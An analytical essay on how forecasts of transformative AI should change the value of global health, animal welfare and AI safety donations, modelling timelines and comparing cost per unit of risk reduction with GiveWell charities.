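These two forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest. An agent that can do ordinary office work might leave henhouses and malaria clinics much as they are for some time, but full automation would not. If minimal AGI arrives around the end of 2027 and Legg is right about the gap, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Treating those dates as medians gives an h of 9% to 16%, while Erdil's median of 2040 gives about 5%. The two values of h in the table are therefore close to those implied by Erdil's forecast and the earlier end of Legg's range.

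Erdil disagrees more directly with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Both estimate the chance that AI speeds up its own development and surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%, which correspond to about 10% and at least 28% a year. In the discussion, Erdil gave a lower range of 10% to 20% over three years, or roughly 3% to 7% a year. They differ mainly because Kokotajlo finds it much more plausible that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude without more computing hardware.

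Other recent forecasts are closer to Kokotajlo's. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the DeepMind founder expects human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. That puts h at 33% for the first year, assuming nobody slows development down.

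Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that most were too slow. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, were furthest behind. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Erdil has also shifted toward shorter timelines. An earlier episode of Patel's podcast, with Erdil as one of two guests, opened with the case that AGI would take another three decades.

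This is a good reason to distrust a very low h. But Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do, whereas a donor needs to know when AI will change a particular project's results. The delays in manufacturing, regulation and delivery described in the previous section separate an AI advance from its effect on a project, so the right h may be lower for malaria than for software.

A donor who is unsure which forecast is right should average the project values that the forecasts produce, not the values of h. Suppose the donor thinks h is equally likely to be 30% or 2%, where 2% represents a world in which AI progress stalls. At r = 0, the slow project keeps 2% of its value if h is 30% and 78% if h is 2%, for an average of 40%. Using the average h of 16% would give only 13%. A reasonable chance that AI takes a long time therefore leaves slow projects with much more expected value than a single middling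 forecast suggests.

### How the model treats real projects

The payoff years below are rough guesses for illustration. The figures assume r is zero, so they are the least value each project could keep, unless AI made the project's effects harmful.

| Project | Years of benefit | Kept if h = 5% | Kept if h = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from a malaria net | 1–3 | 90% | 73% |
| Shrimp stunning equipment | 2–11 | 72% | 39% |
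| Cage-free commitment | 3–12 | 69% | 33% |
| Life of a child saved by a net | 2–61 | 29% | 8% |
| Higher adult income after deworming | 10–49 | 26% | 3% |
| Cultivated meat research | 15–34 | 30% | 3% |
| Academic field for wild animal welfare | 20–39 | 23% | 1% |

Malaria nets appear twice because the project is short but its benefits last for decades. A net wears out within about three years, but a child it saves may live another sixty, nearly all of them after transformative AI is likely to arrive.

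When a net saves a child's life, the years after AI's arrival are lost only if the child doesn't survive it or lives so badly afterwards that those years have no value. Ignoring everything after the first ten years, as some people suggest for animal projects, would therefore be a strange way to value a net, because it would remove about 86% of a 70-year life. If we take Ord's 1 in 10 risk of existential catastrophe from AI as a rough guide, r would be about 0.9, and the saved life would keep 91% of its value at an h of 15%. If AI brings longer and healthier lives, r could be above 1.

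A donor who was certain that safe and powerful AI would arrive next year could go further and fund whatever keeps the most people alive until then. For that donor, cheaper bed nets that wear out after a year might be a better buy than standard ones, but few donors have grounds for that much certainty.

Programmes that raise later income have a weaker case. The case for deworming pills, which are cheap, rests largely on evidence that treated children earn more as adults. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, an essay on global health work with economic aims, argues that anyone who expects AI to go well within about ten years should be much less excited about such programmes. If AI makes everyone far richer, a small raise decades from now may matter little, and even if that raise adds to the gains from AI, nobody can predict much about wages in that world.

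How much the raise from deworming still matters depends on how deworming increases income. Suppose AI makes a worker ten times richer. In Open Philanthropy's unit, a 1% raise is worth the same to anyone, so a treatment that raises income by 5% keeps all its value and r is 1. If the treatment instead adds a fixed $50 a year, it is worth only about a tenth as much to that worker, so r is about 0.1. If machines do the work that the healthier adult would have done, there is no raise and r is zero.

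One reader replied to the essay that AI has to go well for poor people in poor countries in particular, and that earlier technological revolutions did not benefit everyone equally. Another reader answered that the Industrial Revolution probably did more to reduce poverty than any known health programme. The first reader agreed that it reduced poverty but said the gains took a long time to arrive. They added that the people who model these programmes presumably assume fairly high growth already, so a boom thirty years from now might change their estimates only modestly.

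The reply is right that deworming loses value when the new wealth reaches the people who took the pills, which could be long after AI reaches the laboratories. This justifies a lower h for income programmes, but they would still lose value if AI took the jobs before then. A short timeline clearly favours a programme that saves lives now over one that raises wages in 2040.

### Should effects on animals after the change count for nothing?

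Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly think about AI rather than animals, spent a few days on this question at the request of Anima International, a farmed animal charity. They divide the future into a fairly normal era and one transformed by AI, and recommend counting a project's effects in the transformed era as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last.

One example is a pledge by McDonald's to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which may lose value if transformative AI comes soon. Once AI has upended the economy and human labour has lost its value, McDonald's may ignore the pledge, or there may be no McDonald's, no cages or no eggs. Someone who expects the company to honour the pledge for only ten more years should count only the suffering it prevents in those years.

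This changes existing estimates a good deal. One analysis of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that corporate commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West drew an alternative curve with a median of 9 years, though they call it oversimplified. At a constant yearly rate, about 2% of commitments would lose relevance each year under the first assumption and about 7% under the second. They also suggest a cruder rule of ignoring any benefits more than ten years away.

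One reader questioned the estimate of zero by describing six possible worlds in 2050. In three, the pledge is irrelevant because no physical humans remain, food has changed completely, or people no longer want McDonald's. In the other three, the pledge could survive because McDonald's survives radical change, AI turns out to be more like the internet, or AGI never arrives. The reader didn't think the first three were obviously more likely. West replied that companies have already used a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and that a revolution in the world economy would give them a stronger excuse. West added that a McDonald's run by robots would probably soon find something more profitable than battery cages, which might be better or worse for hens.

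The disagreement is about r. If the six worlds were equally likely, AGI would arrive in five of them and the pledge could survive in two of those five, so r would be 0.4. Another reader gave a 65% chance to a world without physical humans, 15% to a complete change in food and 15% to no AGI, which makes r about 0.06 at most. For the cage-free commitment in the table, with h at 15%, the share of value kept is 60% on the first view and 37% on the second. On both views, the campaign keeps a substantial part of its value because some of the hens leave their cages before the transformation.

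However, a pledge that survives doesn't necessarily deserve full credit. Another reply noted that shoppers made rich by automation might barely notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs, and would then buy them or accept a law requiring them. In that world, the pledge would survive without changing anything. This makes the lower figures for r more believable even if humanity doesn't disappear.

Vaintrob and West also reject the common argument that even a tiny chance of improving the transformed era outweighs anything done today because that era could contain so many animals. They answer that an effect nobody can explain in concrete terms is about as likely to be harmful as helpful. For instance, teaching an AI fixed rules about how to treat farmed animals might lead it to keep farms going after everyone else had lost interest in them. West gives the example of a proposed declaration of rights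 that would protect all beings from disruptive changes to their genes. This could prevent people from breeding farmed animals that feel less pain.

That is a fair demand of speculative projects. Treating unexplained effects as zero on average is reasonable, but a hard cut-off at ten years is less so. With h at 5%, a project that pays equal benefits in years 11 to 20 would keep 46% of its value even at r = 0, but the cut-off would give it no value. The rule suits people who accept the review's prediction that little in the world will be the same by about 2035.

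### How quickly do animal projects pay off?

If only the normal era counts, a project's value depends in large part on how quickly it takes effect. Hazo's *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, written in response to the review, uses supply chains to estimate how soon an animal could benefit in the best case.

Persuading people to eat less meat reduces the number of farmed animals only after a delay. Farmers in the United States slaughter beef cattle at 18 to 22 months, so they have already bred most of the cattle they will slaughter in the next year and a half. If demand falls tomorrow, the price drops first and the number of cattle falls later. Chickens raised for meat live only weeks, but they come from several generations of breeding birds, and breeders need time to shrink those flocks.

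How soon a corporate commitment brings benefits depends on what the company has to change. Cage-free farming means refitting barns or building new ones, which can take years. Farmers who expect the demand start building early, but in those cases the campaign changed less. The campaigns that make the most difference may be the ones producers didn't prepare for, and their benefits take longest to arrive.

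New equipment can take effect much faster. A slaughter plant can install a gas stunning system, a hatchery can install a machine that identifies male chicks before they hatch, and a fishing boat can carry an electric stunner. A few hatcheries and slaughterhouses serve many farms, so each machine affects a lot of animals. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives stunners directly to producers and says it usually takes six to eight months to go from a signed agreement to a working machine. But each machine's benefits are spread over about ten years, so this project keeps only 39% of its value in the table when h is 15%.

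Hazo thought slower-growing chicken breeds might take the longest, since breeders have to build up great-grandparents, then grandparents, then parents. A reader who works on corporate commitments replied that companies have already started this process, so expanding it now takes a year or two. The reader also noted that many cage-free pledges are phased in from the start, that barns near the end of a flock's life can change over quickly, and that a better breed does far more for a chicken than a better slaughter method. A donor who looked only at speed would choose the stunning system. But if a change of breed does three times as much good and arrives two years later, it is still about 2.2 times as valuable when h is 15% and r = 0.

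In the same discussion, West suggested that if farming will become irrelevant in ten years and a farm takes five years to build, delaying construction by five years is as good as preventing it. Another commenter pointed out that the delay removes the same five years of farming however long farming lasts. These points are compatible because short timelines don't change the value of the delay but do reduce the value of longer-lasting alternatives. For example, saving 5 animals a year for ten years spares 50 whether farming lasts ten years or twenty. Saving 4 a year for as long as farming exists spares 80 if it lasts twenty years, but only 40 if it lasts ten.

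AI will also change these projects before any transformation. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* suggests that campaigners could use AI to choose targets and to check farm footage and supply records for broken promises. Companies could use similar tools to argue that closely monitored hens don't need to leave their cages. These effects change b_t in the early years of the model, but nobody yet has good evidence about which side will benefit more. Lobbying governments may speed up least because it depends on personal trust, and the meat industry has the advantage there.

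### Does AI decide the case for fast projects?

An animal welfare donor who had moved towards fast projects because of AI later argued that the case for fast projects doesn't depend much on AI. Any plan that needs fifteen years also needs funding, stable politics and officials who still care about the environment throughout. If each condition had a 97% chance of holding in a given year, the chance of all three holding for fifteen years would be about 25%. Adding a 5% yearly chance of transformative AI would lower that to 12%. In this example, AI halves the plan's chance of success, but the other risks reduce it more, by three-quarters.

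The donor also noted that shrimp stunning didn't look much worse than the slower projects before anyone considered AI, so a modest discount may be enough to put it ahead. This is the strongest part of the reply, because a small change in h can change which of two projects ranks higher only when they are close. The donor guessed that AI improves fast projects relative to slower ones by a factor of perhaps three or four, which corresponds to an h of about 10% to 13% in the model with r = 0.

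A long-term project can still be a better choice than a short-term one if it would do enough more good. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is largely unchanged after ten years, and the long-term project achieves nothing otherwise. It would then need to be worth more than about ten times as much as a short-term project that keeps all its value. The donor's suggested multiple of five is too low under these assumptions. Some donors would refuse the long-term project even at twenty times the value because they dislike a 90% chance of achieving nothing, and that preference may explain much of the enthusiasm for fast projects.

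Funders can also prepare by keeping money and plans ready in case a clear warning comes. A funder who learned that transformative AI was a year away could move everything into projects that help immediately. This option makes slow projects less risky today, provided the funder would recognise the warning and the fast projects could use the money in time.

### Cultivated meat and the study of wild animals

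Laboratory research on cultivated meat does badly on both parts of the model. Hazo calls it one of the clearest cases in which help may come too late, because companies sell only tiny amounts of cultivated meat and there is a limit to how fast a new industry can grow. AI might also do the remaining research itself, which would push r towards zero.

The work on regulation and policy that Conrad favours has a much higher r. If AI makes the product cheap and tasty, a ban on selling it will harm animals far more than it does now. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* makes a similar case for persuading canteens and caterers to serve more plant-based food today. Advocates would learn what works and build relationships with institutions, so they would be ready to use better products when they appear. As AI advances, a grant for growing cells could therefore lose value while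 a grant for fighting bans, within the same cause, gains value.

Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds and promotes research on the welfare of wild animals, has applied this kind of reasoning to its own strategy. It expects the field to need about 20 years before decision-makers take its findings seriously. The chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by then is 36% if h, the annual chance of its arrival, is 5%, and 4% if h is 15%.

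The charity concludes that building an academic field is somewhat less valuable if AI comes within 20 years, but still worthwhile. A field supplies researchers, and AI assistants might replace many of them. But the charity argues that because the subject is so new and broad, 500 scientists with ten AI assistants each may still achieve much more than 50 scientists with ten each. A field also supplies legitimacy. If AI suddenly makes it possible to help wild animals on a large scale, somebody with authority has to believe that their suffering matters, and very few people in government have heard the idea.

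The charity exists to build a field, so it has an interest in finding that fields remain useful. Its more specific recommendations are convincing, though, because they involve changing what it does. AI should speed up theory and modelling long before it can take blood samples from wild animals, so the charity would shift towards physiological experiments and data collection. It would also give more weight to public communication and to disagreements with conservationists, who generally want people to leave nature alone.

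Vaintrob and West give some indirect support for wild animal research. They expect new technology to replace farmed animals much as tractors replaced oxen, so most of the animals left in a transformed world would be ones that people keep for sentimental reasons, above all wildlife. If they are right, wild animal research is among the projects least likely to produce results before transformative AI arrives, but among those more likely to matter afterwards. A small grant to sustain the field therefore makes more sense than a large one to build it quickly.

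### Which projects gain?

Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons are the clearest case of r above 1. Clatterbuck gave them as an example of work that AI makes more valuable. Suppose 1,000 people now have the skill to make a dangerous pathogen, AI raises that number to 10,000, and the same small fraction want to make one. A control that stops half of attempts would then prevent ten times as many. If the control's benefits come in years 8 to 17 and r is 10, its value rises about fivefold when h is 5% and almost ninefold when h is 15%.

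The relevant event here could come well before transformative AI, since a system only has to guide a novice through the work. These controls should therefore have a higher h than projects on farming or malaria, which counts in their favour. The gain would be smaller if AI also helped people find substitutes for the restricted materials, so physical controls that are hard to evade should gain more than lists of forbidden ingredients.

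For animals, Vaintrob and West mainly suggest watching for decisions that could become permanent. The United States government buys surplus farm products, which keeps some animal farming profitable even when demand is weak. If lawmakers extended such rules and AI systems enforced them, farms could keep operating after people stopped eating the meat. Preventing this would be extremely valuable, but the review found no specific opportunity ready for funding and recommends looking for one before spending much.

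In global health, the most substantial attempt to find such projects came from Coefficient Giving, which wrote in 2026 that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth did not focus on the possibility of transformative AI. Its *Request for Proposals* offered $10 million to $30 million for work that would help AI improve health and incomes, especially among the world's poor, with applications open until August 21. It excluded "AI for good", meaning AI tools built for particular health or education problems. Arizona State University stressed this restriction in its *Funding Opportunity* (2026), which passed the call on to researchers in June. A separate fund covers catastrophic risks.

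The call describes several possible futures that would favour different projects. In one, AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and the main obstacle becomes testing, approving and delivering treatments. In another, growth is so fast that ending poverty becomes technically possible, but nobody has arranged for the poor to receive a share. In a third, AI automates the call centres and software outsourcing that poor countries hoped would make them richer, and shrinks the wage taxes that pay for their clinics. Mousa, the programme officer who announced the call, wrote that the funder did not expect applicants to work out which of these will happen.

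Its example grants range from essays to new organisations. For under $100,000, someone might map which stages of drug development AI will speed up, or work out whether funders should weigh health against income differently. Larger grants might pay for research on taxes that don't depend on wages, a quarterly survey of jobs exposed to AI, or a team inside a government that redesigns cash support for people who lose work. The funder wanted any research to have a clear route to a real decision, and was particularly keen to start new organisations.

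Clinical trial capacity in poor countries fits the timing model especially well. It takes years to build, which would normally make it a poor choice under short timelines. But if AI produces many new drugs, each trial site can test far more useful treatments, so r is well above 1. If AI progress stalls, the sites can still test ordinary drugs. The project also passes Vaintrob and West's test because there is a concrete reason to expect the benefit to last.

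Designing a global institution to share AI's wealth with the poor depends much more on transformative AI than the trial sites do, because it does almost no good unless AI creates that wealth. If the institution could operate in years 8 to 17, the chance that AI has already arrived would average 85% across those years at an h of 15%, and 47% at an h of 5%. A wealthy government would also have to agree to fund it, and neither figure accounts for that. The trial sites are the safer choice for a donor who doubts short timelines.

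## Does direct AI work beat the best work in other causes?

Many health and animal projects would keep much of their value even if transformative AI came soon. But direct AI work, such as safety research, policy and security, might still do far more good with the same money, and Shah asked whether it would.

The main argument for AI work is scale. Extinction would kill everyone, so even a very small reduction in its probability is worth a lot of money. A donor can calculate the smallest reduction that would be enough, counting only people alive today.

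According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, which it last updated in September 2025, saving a life costs between $3,500, through vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, through malaria nets. At $3,500 a life, $1 billion saves about 286,000 people. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the same money spent on AI risk saves as many in expectation if it cuts the chance of extinction by

286,000 / 8.3 billion = 0.0034 percentage points

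To match malaria nets, $1 billion of AI work would need to reduce extinction risk by 0.0022 percentage points. AI work matches vitamin A supplementation if it removes one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of extinction risk for $2.9 billion. GiveWell's figures are averages for grants it directed from 2022 to 2024. Another $1 billion would also have to fund less promising health work, so the true threshold for AI work is probably somewhat lower.

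The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed from each $1 billion of helpful AI work |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now count, and all the money helps | 0.0034 points |
| One future generation of the same size counts equally | 0.0017 points |
| The donor compares years of life, not lives | 0.0069 points |
| Only a tenth of the money has any effect | 0.034 points |
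| A tenth helps and a twentieth does equal harm | 0.069 points |
| The alternative is a hen campaign | 0.040 points |

The third row adjusts for age. A small child saved by vitamin A may live another 60 years, while extinction ten years from now would take perhaps 30 years from the average person alive today. The last row also compares years of life. It combines Rethink Priorities' estimate that cage-free campaigns help 10 hens per dollar with the assumption that each hen's gain is worth a hundredth of a year of human life.

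Counting more of the future lowers the threshold much further. If extinction would prevent a thousand future lives for every person alive, and the donor doesn't discount them, a reduction of 0.0000034 points would be enough. But counting future lives doesn't justify a project that raises the risk, because it multiplies the harm too. If as much of the money does harm as good, it can't meet any threshold.

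### Worth it for a government, but not necessarily for a donor

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes an economic case for AI safety spending that also leaves out benefits to future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

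If s is the share of GDP that a country spends on reducing the risk, the best level satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of average consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the product is 1.8%, so the country should spend almost 2% of its GDP on reducing the risk.

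The full model gives higher figures. Its baseline is a 1% risk of extinction, arriving in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. When Jones varied the inputs across 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them. In most of those cases, the risk was low and money could do little to reduce it.

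The effectiveness of spending is an assumption in this model. In response to *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude), a forum post about the paper, one reader asked where the figure for risk reduction per dollar came from. Another thought global health would save orders of magnitude more lives for the same money.

By the model's numbers, the second reader is right. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so in the baseline the first $1 billion cuts the risk by roughly 0.000012 points. The cut would have to be nearly 300 times as large to match vitamin A. Even if every input on risk and effectiveness takes its most favourable value from the main simulations, the first $1 billion falls short by a factor of about 11.

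The model can still be right about what the United States should do. When the government gives up some American consumption to reduce AI risk, the alternative it considers saves an American life for about $10 million. A donor can save a life for $3,500, so the same AI project can be good value for the government but poor value for a donor.

None of this shows that AI work does less good per dollar than vitamin A supplementation. Jones chose a smooth curve to study spending of several percent of GDP, and the first few billion dollars could do far more than that curve implies. To compare the two, a donor needs an estimate of what AI safety work achieves at its current level of funding.

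### What does a dollar of AI safety work buy?

GiveWell estimates both the cost of a charity's output and the cost of the outcome that matters. A year of vitamin A supplements for one child costs about $2 and saving a life costs $3,500, so the charity has to give supplements to about 1,750 children for a year to save one life. Many good studies support the link between supplements and survival, though their results vary.

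An AI safety charity can count outputs such as papers or trained researchers, but nobody can run a trial to measure how much they reduce extinction risk. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, suggests partial substitutes. For example, a research fellowship could compare applicants it barely accepted with applicants it barely rejected. This would show how the fellowship affects people's careers, but someone would still have to guess how those careers affect extinction risk.

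Sempere, who wrote the essay some years before publishing it, estimates the value of technical AI safety research from four inputs:

- The AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- It has 300 to 10,000 members.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked for an average of 3 to 7 years so far.

Treating each range as a probability distribution gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. At the median, the research does about 110 times as much good as vitamin A, counting only people alive now. At $1.25 billion, it still does 2.3 times as much, but that advantage almost disappears if the donor compares years of life, and a hen campaign would do much more good than the research.

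The result depends mostly on the first input, which is a judgement with almost nothing to support it. Sempere reasons that the reduction isn't completely insignificant, so it is above 0.01%, and that it is definitely below 5%, so 2% is a reasonable upper limit. The lower limit keeps the estimate above break-even, but someone who doubts that the field has achieved anything would reject it. If all four inputs are at their worst, the cost is $10.5 billion per basis point and vitamin A is much more cost-effective.

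The estimate also deliberately leaves out harm, on the grounds that technical research is relatively harmless, and it is an average rather than a marginal figure. Sempere argues that MATS, a selective programme that gives new safety researchers mentors, is probably at least as good as the average. SoGive, the charity that commissioned the work, suspected that the risk reduction was larger than Sempere assumed and the community smaller. Either change would make the research look better.

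Other published figures are in the same region:

| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Good done relative to vitamin A |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, technical safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 2.3 to 1,600 times |
| Forum user Linch, from a feel for available grants | $100 million to $1 billion | 3 to 29 times |
| Default project in Rethink Priorities' 2023 model | $130 million to $330 million | 9 to 22 times |

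The last row corrects a figure in Sempere's essay. Sempere reports that the default project cuts the risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the correct cost per basis point is about 80 times higher. Rethink Priorities offered the project as an illustration, not a measured result, and its current methodology still lists how much particular projects can reduce extinction risk as an uncertain assumption.

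Some figures are much larger, such as Open Philanthropy's $20 billion per basis point, but that was an estimate of what removing a basis point is worth compared with global health, not what it costs. Sempere thinks people often confuse the two and overvalue AI projects as a result. An AI project that removes a basis point for $1 billion beats vitamin A but is still a bad use of money if another AI project does it for $27 million.

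All three rows favour AI work, but they are much weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because each depends on someone's judgement of how much the field can achieve. Better estimates aren't coming quickly. In the discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel pointed out that estimates are less worth producing because AI changes so fast that they soon go out of date. The funding platform Manifund had published an analysis of AI safety YouTubers but had no others on the way in April 2026. One *informal survey on AI grantmaking* simply asked people to trade off projects, such as a modest improvement in American AI policy against a number of explanatory videos.

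### How a small donation could matter in a problem that costs billions

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) compares preventing extinction to voting. A donation to alignment research matters only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs, in the same way that a vote matters only if it breaks a tie. Dickens guesses that a solution would cost about $100 billion and that people will spend about $1 billion. Both guesses are so uncertain that the true figures could well be close together, despite the hundredfold gap.

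The result depends heavily on how uncertain the guesses for cost and spending are. Suppose the logarithm of each follows a bell curve centered on the guess. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7 for each, raising spending by 1%, or about $10 million, adds 0.0014 percentage points to the chance of a solution. If one standard deviation is a factor of 10, the same $10 million adds 0.045 points. If a solution would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, these figures imply about $700 million and $22 million per basis point of extinction risk. Assuming more uncertainty therefore makes the work look 32 times as cost-effective, which is a reason to be wary of the method.

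Dickens built the model to compare technical research with policy. Using what the essay calls "made-up numbers", it estimated that a donation to policy did about three times as much good as a donation to research. More pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, but research came out ahead if alignment had a nearly even chance of success without government help. Dickens had already decided to fund policy and openly said that the model would have been changed if it had favored research. The range from under 1 to over 1,000 shows that choosing between AI projects can matter more than choosing between AI and health.

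### Is any future neutral with respect to AI?

Longtermists, who think most of what matters morally lies in the long-run future, can argue for AI work without these estimates. According to a 2022 version of the argument, AI is far more likely to make the future extremely good or extremely bad than to leave it neutral, though a misaligned AI might turn out harmless. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. An aligned one could speed up the growth of whatever people value, and a small early difference in growth becomes enormous over centuries. The conclusion is that nearly all longtermists who put impact first should work on AI, including most of those with a background in biology.

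The 2022 argument is that AI work starts so far ahead of work in other causes that it stays ahead even with diminishing returns.

Whether direct AI work beats the best work in other causes depends on how much more important AI risk is than other problems. In Ord's estimates, AI is about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. If returns are logarithmic and both problems are equally tractable, that advantage disappears once AI work has three times the funding. The 2022 argument relies on a much larger advantage, based on the claim that Ord greatly overestimates the risk from pandemics. On this view, a pathogen would have to kill almost everybody, since perhaps a thousand survivors could rebuild. Critics replied that a collapse short of extinction could also ruin the long-run future, and that people who know of plausible extinction scenarios have good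 reason not to publish them. The claim that diminishing returns don't matter therefore depends on a disputed forecast of pandemic risk.

The claim that no future is neutral also doesn't show that the next dollar changes which future we get. A particular AI project could make no difference even if AI determines how the future goes.

### MacAskill's wider field and the mixed portfolio

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, agrees that the arrival of advanced AI matters enormously but doubts that more safety research is the best response. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he argues that the movement should take on neglected problems that "AI safety" doesn't normally cover. These include what character AI systems should have, whether they can be harmed and what rights they should have, how AI could help a few people seize power, AI-driven persuasion,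 and who will govern space. Under his proposal, work on global health, animals, AI safety and pandemics would continue, while about 15% of people in the movement would work mainly on the new areas for now, rising to 30% or more.

The case for working in the new areas is mostly that they are neglected. Fellowships such as MATS supply a steady flow of safety researchers, and some safety jobs start at around $1 million a year including shares. The new areas have almost no training programmes. MacAskill expects that someone who enters one of them will generally do more good than an additional technical safety researcher.

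Neglect also makes these areas hard to fund. A donor who wants to spend $1 million on AI character this year may find nobody to give it to. MacAskill acknowledges that these areas can't yet absorb many people and compares them to AI risk in about 2014. For a while, a few people would do the groundwork while most stayed elsewhere, ready to move. The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since little else would then matter. However, MacAskill reports that several people with much higher estimates of that risk still agree to some degree.

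This proposal compares new AI work with existing AI work. It gives no estimate that would let a donor compare either with vitamin A.

Other funders keep a mixed portfolio. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, announced in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that it was renewing its support for global health early and increasing it. It had already committed over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and believes the money has saved more than 100,000 lives. Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund is also mixed.

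Doubts about the risk from AI are another reason to fund a mix of causes. The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weaker than they look, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive. But the doubts have to be large to change a donor's choice, unless AI work had only a small lead to begin with. If AI work were 110 times as good as vitamin A, a donor who halved their estimate of the risk would still consider it 55 times as good.

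### Does effort aimed at short timelines have more leverage?

People who choose to work on AI still have to decide which scenario to prepare for. In Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the common view that they should focus on transformative AI arriving very soon because fewer people are ready for it and the danger is greater.

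Leverage here means the good that an effort would do if a given timeline turned out to be right, regardless of how likely that timeline is. The comparison covers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Reducing the risk of an AI takeover is worth

cut in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

and the second factor also varies with the date. A very early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize control, and a very late one gives authoritarian governments, China's above all, more influence. Each author estimated the chance that a future without takeover goes about as well as it could:

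| AI research automated by | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these numbers, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario.

According to the note, experienced researchers and policy staff who can start at once may well manage this, but donors probably can't, because new projects take time to hire and train people. Money also has longer to grow on a later timeline. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by between two and six. Donors might also later be able to hire large numbers of AI researchers under human control. The note therefore suggests that people doing direct work aim at the early part of a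 two-to-ten-year range and donors at the later part.

For work that improves the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups, the two factors are

improvement in the future × chance of avoiding takeover

A takeover is probably less likely if AI comes later, because society would have longer to prepare. Forethought therefore tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years for this work. The work covers much of what MacAskill wants the movement to take up.

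The authors say that making these estimates on a different day could have changed which timeline ranked first. In the two earlier scenarios, their estimates of the value of avoiding a takeover also differ by a factor of four or five, far more than either author thinks that value varies between 2027 and 2035. But their main point doesn't depend on the numbers. People who argue for focusing on short timelines usually consider how much risk someone could remove, but overlook how much the future would then be worth. The practical point about donors is stronger than it was in January, because the end of 2027 is now only about a year away and very few new organisations could hire a team and finish useful work by then.

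### AI projects that are crowded, late or harmful

A donor who has decided to fund AI work still has much to decide, because projects differ in how soon they help. A safety fellowship for students takes effect slowly and is most useful if transformative AI is ten years away. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants partly to help regulators test advanced AI systems, and those grants could help much sooner.

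Some kinds of AI work are also more crowded than others. In a review of neglected AI projects commissioned by Rethink Priorities, Dickens cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Dickens estimates that work to get safety measures adopted receives less than a tenth as much funding as research, and thinks much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away.

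The same review makes a quick case for work to ensure that AI treats animals well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes will still be bad for animals, and that this work gets 5% of the resources of AI safety. If marginal returns are inversely proportional to funding, the next dollar does 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 times as much good there as in AI safety generally. This estimate assumes that both problems are equally tractable and both failures equally bad, and either assumption could be wrong.

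The most worrying difference is that some AI safety work may increase the danger. Sempere notes that the community around AI risk helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators who cared less about safety. Warning people that AI will be very powerful may have persuaded some of them to build it. Sempere suggests this particular harm may be over, since everybody now knows AI is powerful.

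Other harms are happening now. Dickens lists safety strategies that directly oppose each other. Some groups want to build more capable models to study them, while others want to stop anyone from building them. Some cooperate with AI companies that others campaign against. If slowing AI down is the right approach, funding work that speeds it up in the name of safety does harm, and if it is the wrong approach, funding the campaigns does harm. A donor who funds both sides as a hedge may be funding work that cancels out.

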